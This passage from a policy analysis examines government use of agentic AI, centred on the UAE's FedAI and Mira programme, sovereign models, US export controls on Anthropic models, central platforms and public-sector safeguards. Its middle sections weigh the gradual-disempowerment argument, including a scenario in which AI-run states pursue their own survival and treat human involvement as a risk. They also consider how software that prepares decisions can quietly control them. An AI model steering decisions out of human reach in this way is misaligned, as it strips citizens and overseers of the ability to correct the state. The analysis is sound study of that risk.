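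The government calls FedAI sovereign. The term seems to describe where the systems run and who controls access to them, rather than who made them. It is unclear how many of the agents will depend on American models.

From March 2027, the public will be able to type or speak requests for government services to an assistant called Mira. The Cabinet has told every federal body to connect its services to Mira. Al-Ittihad's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) describes it as the unified and exclusive platform for government services. If that means the existing websites and apps will close, people whose requests Mira misinterprets may have no other way to apply online.

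The UAE Cabinet has centralised data and oversight as well as software. In April it approved a policy under which government bodies collect a person's data once and then share it. The country has also put AI, data and cybersecurity under a new Cabinet-level authority, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*. But the programme covers only the federal government. Each emirate has its own government, and Abu Dhabi, the largest, has started a separate AI initiative with OpenAI.

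### What the UAE has delivered

The UAE has delivered much less than it has announced. In May 2026 it launched four agents. According to the official account, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026), the procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the customer-service agent finds information for staff, and the tax audit agent improves the checking of data. These three seem to inform or recommend. The fourth, for technical support, manages computer services and may act by itself, but it doesn't decide anyone's claim.

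In June the government gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to launch a service run by AI agents. But the last of the three phases was only planning, and was due to produce "initial execution plans", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*. In September, Middle East AI News reported that officials were still reviewing a survey of services and priorities, and that the launches were to come next. The OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents classified the whole plan as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had yet reported any harm, according to *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (OECD, 2026).

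The 50% target is also hard to check, partly because its wording has softened. In April and May officials described agents that would make decisions independently, as in Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The strategy approved in November refers to models "supported by Agentic AI", so a ministry could meet that version of the target without letting AI decide anything.

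It is also unclear whether the government will count services or transactions. Federal bodies offered 1,633 digital services in 2025 and completed more than 308 million digital transactions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The government could reach 50% of services by converting the 817 least-used ones, although agents would then handle very few transactions. If the 100 busiest services account for half of all transactions, it could reach 50% of transactions by converting only those, which make up 6% of services.

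The strategy's target of improving the quality and accuracy of government work by 90% has a similar problem. If 95% of decisions are correct now, accuracy can't rise by 90%. Errors could fall by 90%, from 5% of decisions to 0.5%, but checking that would require a published error rate from before the government started using the agents.

### What officials still control

Officials keep considerable formal authority. Each ministry or federal body has a team, led by its minister or head, that sets targets and chooses how to measure them, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* (Dubai Media Office). The government plans to train 80,000 federal employees. It has adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" for policy and strategy work, according to *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (Middle East AI News). Faisal (2026)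 writes in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* that AI systems and human reviewers will continuously audit an "Agent Control Tower", but doesn't explain whether the reviewers can switch an agent off.

The incentives favour adoption, though. Sheikh Mohammed said in April that the government would assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they made the change and how well they understood and used AI. A director who pauses an agent to investigate mistakes could get a worse assessment. The government has also promised to assess performance continuously as it extends the programme, which might protect such a director, but only if accuracy counts as much as speed.

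The Cabinet has a new system of 32 specialised AI advisers that assesses proposals, estimates their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and makes recommendations. It has also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. Ministers still formally make the decisions, but the advisers work from an approved set of sources. Whoever approves those sources can therefore influence every ministry's proposals at once, and fewer people would notice than if a civil servant had rewritten a briefing.

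The advisers also compare each proposal with best practice around the world. This could change how policies spread. If many cabinets asked similar models what other governments do well, they might get similar answers, and whom they copied would depend partly on which governments the models' sources covered best. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by giving several governments' systems the same policy problem.

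### Whether other governments treat the UAE as a model

The UAE wants other countries to follow it. In May Sheikh Mohammed called the programme "a model that will inspire the world". Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, appealed to both status and rivalry, saying that early adopters would lead international competitiveness rankings and that governments that fell behind risked a widening gap in capability. The UAE has also ratified an agreement with Pakistan on AI and the digital economy, and has offered its school curriculum on AI to education ministries everywhere.

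These are offers, and there is little sign so far that another government has cited the programme as its model. Faisal predicts that others will copy it if it works. Since the programme is less than a year old, the lack of imitators is weak evidence that it won't spread. An identical 50% target elsewhere would be good evidence of copying, because no administrative need would lead a government to choose exactly that number.

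Some features would be hard to copy. The UAE's federal workforce is small, the state is rich, and its national assembly can advise the government but can't block it. In a large democracy, ministries, public-sector unions, legislators and courts would have more chances to delay a single platform or insist on exceptions.

### Digital sovereignty and national models

Digital sovereignty usually means a state's ability to control the digital systems it relies on. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) distinguish two aims the phrase can cover. A state may seek sovereignty over AI, by regulating or replacing the companies that run it, or sovereignty through AI, by using mostly private systems to govern more effectively. They expect states to do both, and so to cooperate and compete with technology companies at the same time. FedAI fits this well, since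 the state controls the gateway while private partners supply much of the technology behind it.

Much of Europe's effort to leave American suppliers concerns ordinary office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software by October 2025. The International Criminal Court in The Hague decided that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Its chief prosecutor, who was under American sanctions, had lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. These cases show that public bodies can leave a dominant supplier, but email is much easier to replace than software that calculates benefits.

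Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, is among the most independent national AI models. Its developers trained it from scratch and published the weights and training methods. They still needed chips from the American company Nvidia, which promotes "sovereign AI" to governments and sells them the hardware for it.

Other national models are adapted from existing ones. Singapore's national AI programme develops SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages. It built a 2025 version on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and other versions on open-weight models from Google and Meta. A university in Abu Dhabi also built the first version of its K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen. Adapting a model costs far less than training one from scratch, and it gives a small country a system that handles its languages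 well.

Digital sovereignty could lead to many independent systems, a few regional blocs, or local systems built on the same foreign models. The third outcome seems the most likely for most countries, because few can afford to keep training models that match the best American and Chinese ones. Countries may then form loose blocs according to which foreign models they use, though Singapore's use of both American and Chinese models suggests that a country doesn't have to stay in one bloc. This is a judgement from a few examples, because nobody seems to have counted how many governments fall into each group.

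A local shell has some value because the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, and a government that runs one can inspect how it behaves and refuse updates. But the government still gets the model's errors and the developer's choices about which subjects the model avoids. It also needs a source of newer models and chips. Downloading a Chinese model therefore protects a government better from sudden withdrawal than from sharing other countries' mistakes.

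### Two American actions against Anthropic

In 2026 the American government twice restricted the use of Anthropic's AI. It directed federal agencies to remove the company's products after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

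| | Directive to federal agencies | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| The government's role | Customer | Regulator |
| Who lost access | Federal agencies | Customers of the two models |
| How it ended | The government was expanding its agreement with Anthropic by October | The models returned after 19 days |

The directive shows how a government can use its purchasing to pressure a company. Anthropic had set limits on how the government could use its AI, and the government responded by threatening the company's sales. If more suppliers expected the same treatment, some would probably drop such limits before a dispute began. A small country that bought little from Anthropic could not have applied similar pressure.

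To find out how easily agencies replaced Claude, researchers would need to know how long each agency took to switch and how many errors its work contained before and after. The government's return to Anthropic suggests agencies still saw some value in its products, but that doesn't mean the company is irreplaceable.

The export-control order has more serious implications for other countries. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the US government now has, in practice, a licensing system for AI models. Customers who had no part in any dispute can lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington. A foreign ministry that lost access could complain to Anthropic, but the company could not reverse the order.

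Suppose a benefits office abroad had used one of the two models to process 400 claims a day. The models were unavailable for about 13 working days, during which 5,200 claims would have arrived. If the remaining staff could process 100 a day by hand, 3,900 would have been waiting on 1 July. If the restored system could then handle 500 a day, with 400 new claims still arriving daily, clearing the backlog would have taken another 39 working days, delaying payments until late August.

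The office could have avoided most of this if it had already tested an older Claude model or a rival company's model. Without a tested substitute, it would have had to choose between waiting and starting a careful replacement that could easily take longer than 19 days, while nobody outside the American government could be sure when the models would return. The harm may have been small, since it is unclear whether any foreign government was using the two models for decisions. The example is more useful as a warning to governments planning to hand over whole procedures.

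A national platform wouldn't necessarily help. If FedAI rented a model that needed the American company's cooperation to run, an export order could stop it for every federal body that uses the gateway, even if the servers were in Abu Dhabi. The order would have less effect if the government had its own copy of the model and could run it without the company. Contracts for national platforms should therefore specify what happens to the model if the supplier can no longer provide it, as well as where the data is stored.

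### Who can stop or change a shared system

Control of a shared system depends on more than who owns it. For example, a benefits office might use a national platform that assesses claims with a model rented from a foreign company.

| Who | Power to stop the system | Power to change its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant | None, beyond an appeal in one case | Very little |
| The benefits office | Only if it may go back to human staff and still has enough of them | Can ask the platform for changes |
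| The platform's operator | Can disconnect one office or all of them | Chooses the model, its instructions and its data |
| The model's developer | Can stop providing the model | Can update it, sometimes with unexpected effects |
| The developer's home government | Can order it withdrawn | Can press the developer for changes |
| Courts and the legislature | Can prohibit it, if they are independent | Can set rules it must follow |

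Several of these people and bodies can halt the system, but far fewer can correct it. The benefits office knows the claimants best and may notice that the model keeps misreading payslips from seasonal work, but it has to persuade the platform's operator to fix the problem. The operator also answers to 49 other agencies and may worry that a change would disrupt their work. Before the platform existed, the office could have called its own supplier or told its staff to ignore the flag.

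Withdrawing a model is also a crude form of control. The American government could take away a model that government offices abroad relied on, but that wouldn't let it choose which claims those offices approved. The platform's operator has subtler and more lasting power, because a small change to the instructions can alter thousands of decisions without interrupting the service. A country might therefore become less exposed to American control while its own ministries become more exposed to control by the platform's operator, an office that few citizens have heard of.

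This can be an advantage if the operator is competent and answers to someone. When a court rules that payslips from seasonal work need different treatment, the operator can correct every agency's software in a day, though a bad change can spread just as quickly. With 50 separate systems, some agencies might still be treating those payslips wrongly a year later.

### The case for central platforms

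Security is probably the greatest advantage of central platforms. Suppose 50 agencies run separate systems, and each system has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. On average, one agency will lose its records every year. A shared platform with a better security team might have only a 0.5% chance. A breach would then happen about once in 200 years, but it would expose all 50 agencies. The average loss would fall to a quarter of one agency's records a year. If holding all the records in one place attracted enough skilled attackers to raise the risk back to 2%, the average loss would be the same as with separate systems, but each breach would still expose all 50 agencies.

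A central gateway also makes auditing easier. An auditor could examine one set of records instead of requesting 50 in different formats, and could see whether an agent in one ministry had caused an error in another. The audit's value depends on who does it. A team that reports to the platform's operator has little reason to publicise the operator's mistakes, and outsiders would find it hard to check a claim that nothing had gone wrong.

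Critics of automation sometimes underestimate the argument for equal treatment, because human decisions can vary enormously. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases, found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 5%. Similar cases could get opposite results depending on the judge. One system applying one rule would remove most of that luck, but it would also apply any mistake in the rule to everyone, which is the drawback of algorithmic monoculture. Central software therefore improves fairness most where the rule is sound and the differences between officials are arbitrary. Where officials differ because they know local circumstances, it may remove the benefit of that knowledge.

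A platform can also save money. If 50 agencies each spend $2 million on their own system, the total is $100 million. If they share a platform that costs $30 million, plus $400,000 to connect each agency, the total is $50 million. Agencies as different as a tax office and a child-protection service may need many exceptions, which would shrink the saving. Lock-in could shrink it further, because agencies that can't leave have to accept whatever the platform charges.

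Some of these benefits don't require one office to control everything. Since 2001 Estonia has used a system called X-Road to connect public databases. Each agency keeps its own records and decides who can access them, and the agencies exchange data directly under common security standards. Finland and Iceland have since adopted the same technology, so governments can copy a decentralised design as well as a centralised one. But X-Road only moves data and doesn't decide claims, and an AI version would be harder to build. Each agency would need to choose its own models and keep staff who could test them, an expense that a central platform is meant to avoid.

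## Whether spread and consolidation reduce human influence over the state

A benefits office that can't change its own software has lost influence to whoever runs the platform. Kulveit and colleagues go much further and argue that as AI takes over the work of government, people in general could lose influence over the state, even if every AI system does what its operators want. Their argument starts from why governments pay attention to people.

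### Why governments answer to people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people influence the state. They do so explicitly when they vote, protest or sue, and implicitly because the state needs them to pay taxes, serve in its army and staff its offices. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every state so far has needed people in these ways. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run the security services, and has to worry that they will stage a coup or stand aside during an uprising.

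AI could weaken the state's need for people in three areas:

- **Taxes.** If AI does most of the work in the economy, most tax revenue will come from the profits it generates. The government will then lose less by neglecting people's health and education.
- **Security.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would leave fewer people in a position to refuse, and would help a government to predict and stop protests.
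- **Law.** Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply general rules to particular people. If AI drafts, interprets and applies the law, people may be unable to understand it without AI's help.

Governments might adopt AI even if they saw this danger. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure from rivalry with other states, the promise of cheaper and faster administration, and the wish for tighter control. A ruler may prefer AI to officials who take bribes, build their own power bases or object on principle. A country that holds back to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the countries where people have the least say. As in the two-government game, both governments would give something up, in this case human influence.

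### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state is a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as examples of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Such a government can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and people who pay little tax take less part in politics.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A policy that cuts those wages and spending by a tenth would cost the government $8 billion. If taxes on AI profits later bring in $80 billion and taxes on wages and spending only $20 billion, the same policy would cost it $2 billion. Ministers could then find the policy more tempting even if they cared about people as much as before.

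*Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI systems process. It argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a token tax could make the problem worse if it replaced taxes on people, because the government would then depend even more on AI for its income. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that redistribution would leave people living on payments from a state that no longer needs them.

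Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The theory also has trouble explaining how retired people are treated. Few of them work and none are likely to be conscripted, yet many rich democracies spend more on pensions than on schools, presumably because retired people vote. A defender of the theory could reply that retirees live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that votes might protect people less if nearly everyone were in the retirees' position. Much of the disagreement is about whether votes are enough to protect people once the state no longer needs their work or military service. Norway and the retirees suggest they can be, but neither case involves a state that could do without almost everybody.

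### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might live well, with less crime, better services and continued elections, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens would find government decisions increasingly hard to understand or challenge. Under absolute disempowerment, people would lose basic freedoms. The state might pursue its own survival, govern through rules that no human could follow, and treat human involvement as a security risk.

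Relative disempowerment can therefore occur even when public services are excellent. Shorter queues and satisfied claimants don't rule it out or count as evidence for it, so any test has to measure people's influence over the state directly.

A government can also hand work to software without losing control of it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that lets software decide every parking appeal keeps its influence if it could return the job to clerks next month.

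### What copying would add

Kulveit and colleagues include rivalry between states in their argument, but they don't examine how governments copy one another more generally. Copying could make a loss of human influence more likely, or harder to reverse, in at least four ways. These are inferences from how copying and shared suppliers work, not findings about AI decision tools.

- **Adoption without local evidence.** A city that buys a tool because others did may hand decisions to software that nobody there has tested. When residents complain, its officials have no results of their own to check the complaints against.
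- **Fewer human-run governments to compare with.** Suppose ten cities use software to assess disability claims, and their refusal rate rises from 12% to 15%. If five similar cities with human examiners stay at 12%, the software is the likely cause. If all fifteen use software, a change in who applies would explain the rise just as well.
- **Simultaneous loss of trained staff.** Suppose ten cities employ 40 claims examiners each. If one city dismisses its examiners and regrets it, it can try to recruit from the 360 who work for the others. If all ten dismiss them in the same few years, there is nowhere to recruit from, and colleges will probably have stopped training new ones.
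- **Shared points of control.** If the ten cities use one platform, anyone who takes control of it gains influence in all ten at once.

The loss of trained staff is probably the most serious of these, because a government can buy different software much faster than it can replace experienced people.

### Whether offices lose the ability to take work back

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that delegation to AI is self-reinforcing. The paper's scenario is set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In it, AI systems direct governments' attention to the most visible crisis, so governments neglect prevention and the experts who worked on it leave. The remaining staff are less able to question the AI's recommendations, which gives their managers a reason to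 delegate more. The systems also keep applying the values their designers gave them after the public's values have changed.

Sahoo turns the loss of human capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change AI recommendations, into an equation:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

After ten years, an office that delegates half its decisions but has its staff keep practicing their skills would have about 66% of its capacity left, compared with about 16% for an office that delegates everything and lets its skills go unused.

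In the simulation, capacity falls past a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With slower assumed rates of decay it takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones 8 to 12. The equation guarantees this endpoint because it leaves out anything that could raise capacity, such as hiring or training, and any steady decline will eventually cross any threshold. The shared endpoint therefore doesn't support Sahoo's claim that the conclusion is robust. The paper is a theoretical argument, and its simulation can't show that real offices are unable to recover.

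The numbers are also unreliable. Sahoo's sources for the 9% rate include a psychology paper on verbal short-term memory with "no temporal decay" in its title. A check against American budget data puts federal prevention spending in 2007 at $150 billion, or 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year.

The basic idea is still plausible, because staff who never assess claims will probably get worse at assessing them. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) reach a similar view without a simulation in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warning that an agency needs enough employees to absorb crises and turnover without losing what it knows. Researchers would need to measure how fast offices lose that knowledge and how much it costs to rebuild.

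### How well each step holds up

| Step in the argument about states | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Governments treat people better because they need them | Fairly good, from history and oil states, though votes can also protect people whom the state doesn't need |
| AI reduces that need | Mostly a forecast, since governments still rely heavily on people's taxes and work |
| Governments adopt AI anyway | Good for cost-cutting, and for control in the case of surveillance, but rivalry is a convincing motive mainly in defence |
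| Votes, courts and budgets can't make up for the lost need | Weak, since courts and councils have stopped several systems |
| The loss is hard to reverse | Mixed, since cities have dropped camera networks quickly but would find it much harder to replace a benefits system |

The argument is therefore stronger on why governments would adopt AI than on what happens to democratic control afterwards, which is the subject of most objections to it.

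### Objections and replies

The OECD's survey suggests that much of the AI in government only helps clerks and leaves the decision with an official. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that whoever prepares a decision can control it without signing it. Emperors of China's Tang dynasty used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages because the regular civil service was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually became more powerful than the chancellor, though the emperor still had the final say on everything. Niu thinks software that finds documents and drafts recommendations is now in a similar position. An official might approve a well-written refusal in one minute but need an hour to check the case file.

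Niu also looked for signs of this in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's score for online government services rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure there the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. Niu suggests that digital administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them, but acknowledges that these governments may have had fewer failures. The sample is also tiny, the main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the score measures online services, not AI assistance. The Tang example is more persuasive than the statistics, though it shows only that assistants can take over decisions, not that drafting software has done so.

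A second objection is that elections, courts and budgets still bind governments. The Dutch court that ruled against SyRI and the American councils that switched off Flock's cameras used ordinary legal powers effectively. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such institutions could continue to exist but lose their effect, for instance if oversight boards needed more AI to understand the AI they were meant to check. Similarly, a legislature can threaten to stop funding a benefits system, but the threat isn't credible if nobody else can pay claimants next month. Robodebt also continued despite years of criticism. Existing controls are slow, but these cases don't show that AI has stopped them from working.

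Some people would gain from automation because human officials can be arbitrary. An asylum seeker whose fate depends on which judge hears the case already has little influence over the state. Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent and legitimate if named humans remain accountable, staff can verify that the systems work, and the bureaucracy keeps its ability to serve the public over the long term. In their view, gaps in responsibility come from design decisions and are not an inevitable result of using AI.

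This is a good case for automating some decisions, but software can apply a rule equally to everyone while the public has no way to change it. Schmitz and Bryson also value the differences between officials, because some will question an instruction or expose wrongdoing when others go along with it. Replacing these officials with AI systems that behave alike could weaken a bureaucracy's resistance to extreme policies.

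Another reason for doubt is that institutions change slowly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expects AI to keep improving quickly, but human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption in safety-critical areas lags decades behind invention. If this is right, governments will have time to notice mistakes, and Sahoo's shorter timelines look unlikely.

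However, Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process that doesn't have to happen by any particular date. The inertia that delays automation could also delay its reversal, so an office that takes ten years to replace its staff with AI might take just as long to rebuild its workforce. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat inertia as a defence either, because although they call institutions a source of stability, they say those institutions need serious reform.

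The last objection is that people have long lived under impersonal systems. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe AI as a "social technology", like markets and bureaucracies. All of these simplify a complicated world so that many people can coordinate, and the simplifications create winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let merchants buy grain without inspecting it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor so that the blend just reached a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. People harmed by an AI system may have the same difficulty, but the struggle over who controls the system would be familiar.

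Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI can replace bureaucracy wholesale. Agencies constantly choose between goals that have no common measure, such as helping unemployed people now or stimulating the economy, and no calculation can settle such a choice objectively. Local officials also adapt rules to circumstances their superiors don't know about.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that markets and bureaucracies have always depended on people who could strike, leak or refuse, which limited the harm these systems could do. The point about goals correctly shows that software can't make political choices neutrally, but it doesn't show that people will go on making them, because a government could let the software choose anyway. Gradual disempowerment is mostly a new name for old conflicts over bureaucracy if AI continues to depend on the cooperation of many people, but if it doesn't, one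 of the oldest limits on state power disappears.

### Loss to AI or transfer to other people

Citizens and officials can lose influence to AI systems, in which case no person controls the outcome. They can also lose it to other people, such as a president, a platform's operator or a company's managers. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with both, but the evidence so far is mostly about influence lost to other people.

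| Case | Who lost influence | Who gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's aged-care tool | Assessors who could not override its results | The health department |
| Flock's shared camera network | Councils that could not control who searched the data | Other police forces and federal agencies |
| The export-control order on two Anthropic models | Anthropic and its customers | The American government |

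In each of these cases, people can still overrule the AI system. Somebody can also identify who gained influence and try to persuade them, sue them or vote them out, although a foreign ministry has few ways to pressure Washington.

A leader could gain a great deal of power if AI replaced the officials who carry out orders. Suppose an unlawful order needs 1,000 officials, each of whom has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of officials to 50, that chance rises to about 60%. Everyone else would then have lost a safeguard against the leader, even though the leader had not lost any control to the AI.

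Farrell and Shalizi quote a passage that Dean Ball wrote shortly before he became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball wrote that orders become distorted as they pass down through an organisation, but he expected AI agents to carry them out in unison. He connected this with the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president has complete authority over the executive branch, and wrote that AI might make such control "more possible than anyone ever imagined".

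Farrell and Shalizi are less sure that leaders would get what they want. Chinese provincial officials manipulated economic statistics when their careers depended on growth, and officials whose careers depended on an AI's assessment could similarly manipulate the documents it reads. AI might therefore change the contest between leaders and subordinates without settling it.

Companies could gain influence too. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a theoretical essay, argues that firms such as Palantir change the nature of the state as they move into health, tax and defence departments, and that AI could bypass the state except as a customer. The evidence on lock-in supports the milder claim that suppliers gain bargaining power over agencies that can't easily leave them. But the American government's treatment of Anthropic shows that a state can still use its power against one of its most important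 suppliers.

Giving everyone a personal AI assistant might not restore citizens' influence. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, points out that companies and governments would have AI too, and could afford more powerful models. A citizen in a dispute with a large organisation can sometimes outsmart its best employee, but a cheap model will probably lose to an expensive one. An organisation's AI systems could also work towards one goal, while those of millions of citizens would have to reconcile different goals. Kulveit thinks that personal assistants would help a little, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering them.

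A transfer of control to other people could eventually become a loss of control to AI. A president who replaces thousands of officials with AI agents also loses the people who could have reported that the agents were wrong. Like the Tang emperor, the president would keep the final say but depend on the agents to prepare the options. This is speculation, but it gives even people who worry mainly about AI a reason to take transfers between people seriously.

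### Signs that influence is falling

Gradual disempowerment is still hard to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says it needs a clear formal definition even within military AI, and suggests tracking it over long periods. Kulveit and colleagues propose watching how complex laws become, how large a role AI has in policy and security, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. These measures are useful for a whole country but too broad to judge a single service. A city or agency could start with four narrower ones.

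| Sign | How to measure it | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that humans reverse | Count the AI recommendations and decisions that staff change | The share falls although errors do not |
| Staff able to run the service without AI | Switch the AI off for a day and count the cases that staff complete correctly | Staff complete fewer cases each year |
| Time needed to change supplier | Move a sample of cases to a rival system and record how long it takes | The time grows from months to years |
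| Success of appeals | Record how many people appeal and how many win | Both numbers fall while independent checks still find errors |

The rate at which staff reverse AI decisions doesn't show what share of the AI's mistakes they catch. Suppose staff reverse 50 out of 10,000 decisions, or 0.5%. If those 50 were the AI's only mistakes, staff caught them all. If the AI made 500 mistakes, staff caught at most 10% and are mostly approving whatever appears on the screen. An agency could find out which is happening by adding 100 cases with known errors to the normal workload and counting how many its staff catch.

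Success rates for appeals are also hard to interpret. A high rate means that the original decisions were often wrong, but also that people can still get them changed. A low rate could mean that the decisions were good or that the reviewers rely on the same model. Sahoo warns that an appeals system that almost never changes a decision can make automated decisions look legitimate, because people see that a procedure exists. A second opinion from people who haven't seen the AI's answer would help show whether a low rate reflects good decisions.

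The four measures also don't show who has gained the influence. To find out, an investigator could pick a rule the software applies, such as how it treats seasonal wages, and ask who can change it and how long a change would take. If a named official in the capital can change it, power has moved to another person. If several agencies and the supplier each say they can't, the problem is closer to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

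The best time to start measuring is before an agency adopts AI, while it can still record how quickly and accurately its own staff decide cases. Neighbouring agencies would provide a further comparison, but only while they still use human staff.

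## Whether safeguards spread by the same routes

Governments have copied limits on AI decision tools as well as the tools themselves, but the limits seem to lag behind. Nearly all of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey use AI in government, but only three require agencies to list their AI uses in a central inventory, and another ten keep a voluntary one, as Das and Guha report in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026). These figures exaggerate the lag somewhat, because the survey counts even limited use of AI, whereas an inventory needs the cooperation of many agencies.

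### Where the main safeguards began

The best history of the early rules is *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership. It draws on more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, mostly in Europe and North America, and on interviews with people who had worked on them. Most of the policies were only two or three years old at the time. Four of the safeguards it describes apply directly to AI decision tools.

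| Safeguard | What it requires | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | An agency publishes a list of its tools and describes each one | Amsterdam and Helsinki, 2020 |
| Impact assessment | An agency works out whom a tool could harm, usually before using it | Canada's federal government, 2019 |
| Right to human review | A person can ask an official to reconsider a decision that software made alone | The European Union's data protection law (GDPR), in force since 2018 |
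| Procurement clause | A supplier accepts terms on transparency and fairness, and is liable if it breaks them | Amsterdam, 2020 |

The right to human review has older roots, since France restricted decisions based only on automated profiling in 1978.

Each safeguard has a weakness in practice. Canadian agencies must publish an impact assessment before they start using an automated system and update it when the system changes, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*. But the 2021 study found that most governments used assessments as internal checklists, often left them unpublished, and did little to involve the people affected. The GDPR's restriction covers only decisions made entirely by software, so an agency can try to avoid it by having an official approve every result. The Schufa ruling makes that harder when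 the official simply follows the score.

A safeguard can also become weaker against the state as it spreads. China's 2021 data protection law resembles the European one and lets people refuse some automated decisions. However, Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, note that the law has broad exemptions for state agencies. It therefore restrains companies far more than it restrains benefit offices.

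Most governments in the first wave acted through voluntary charters or executive decrees, without supporting legislation. Officials told the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership that their agencies wanted to look modern but feared bad publicity, which pushed them towards "responsible innovation". The desire for status can therefore spread safeguards as well as tools. None of the policies explicitly addressed how algorithms might affect the accountability of policymaking as a whole, though some officials were aware of the problem. The early safeguards were designed to protect people from bad decisions and did not cover gradual disempowerment.

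### How alike public registers are

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records of AI systems from national registers and two international collections, which together cover 72 countries. They recorded which of 23 possible fields each register's form contained, such as the system's purpose, its supplier and its legal basis. They measured the similarity of two forms by dividing the number of fields in both by the number in at least one. If two forms have ten fields each and share seven, their similarity is 7/13, or 0.54.

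The average across 120 pairs was 0.53, so a typical pair shared about half its fields. Individual pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. (Das and Guha give the number of registers and collections as 17, but 120 pairs would come from 16.)

Registers that started at about the same time were not clearly more alike, as they might have been if governments had copied one another's forms. The 82 pairs that started within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the other 38 pairs, and chance could easily explain the difference. The registers didn't form clear regional groups either. Chile's and Colombia's were the most similar pair, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's register and a European collection.

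Even strong clustering would not have proved that governments copied one another. Das and Guha decided to treat it only as consistent with diffusion, because governments with the same administrative problem may choose the same fields independently, and the number of ways to describe an AI system is limited. Proving copying would require evidence of contact, such as a borrowed template or an official's account of where the design came from. The lack of clustering doesn't rule out copying either. A government can copy the idea of a register and design its own form, which is how principles tend to spread.

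Most registers leave out the fields that other governments need. Every register listed the system and the organisation responsible for it, but only two had a field for external evaluation, only two had one for risks, and only the American inventory had one for appeals. A register that doesn't report results could even encourage an informational cascade, in which governments adopt a system because others have.

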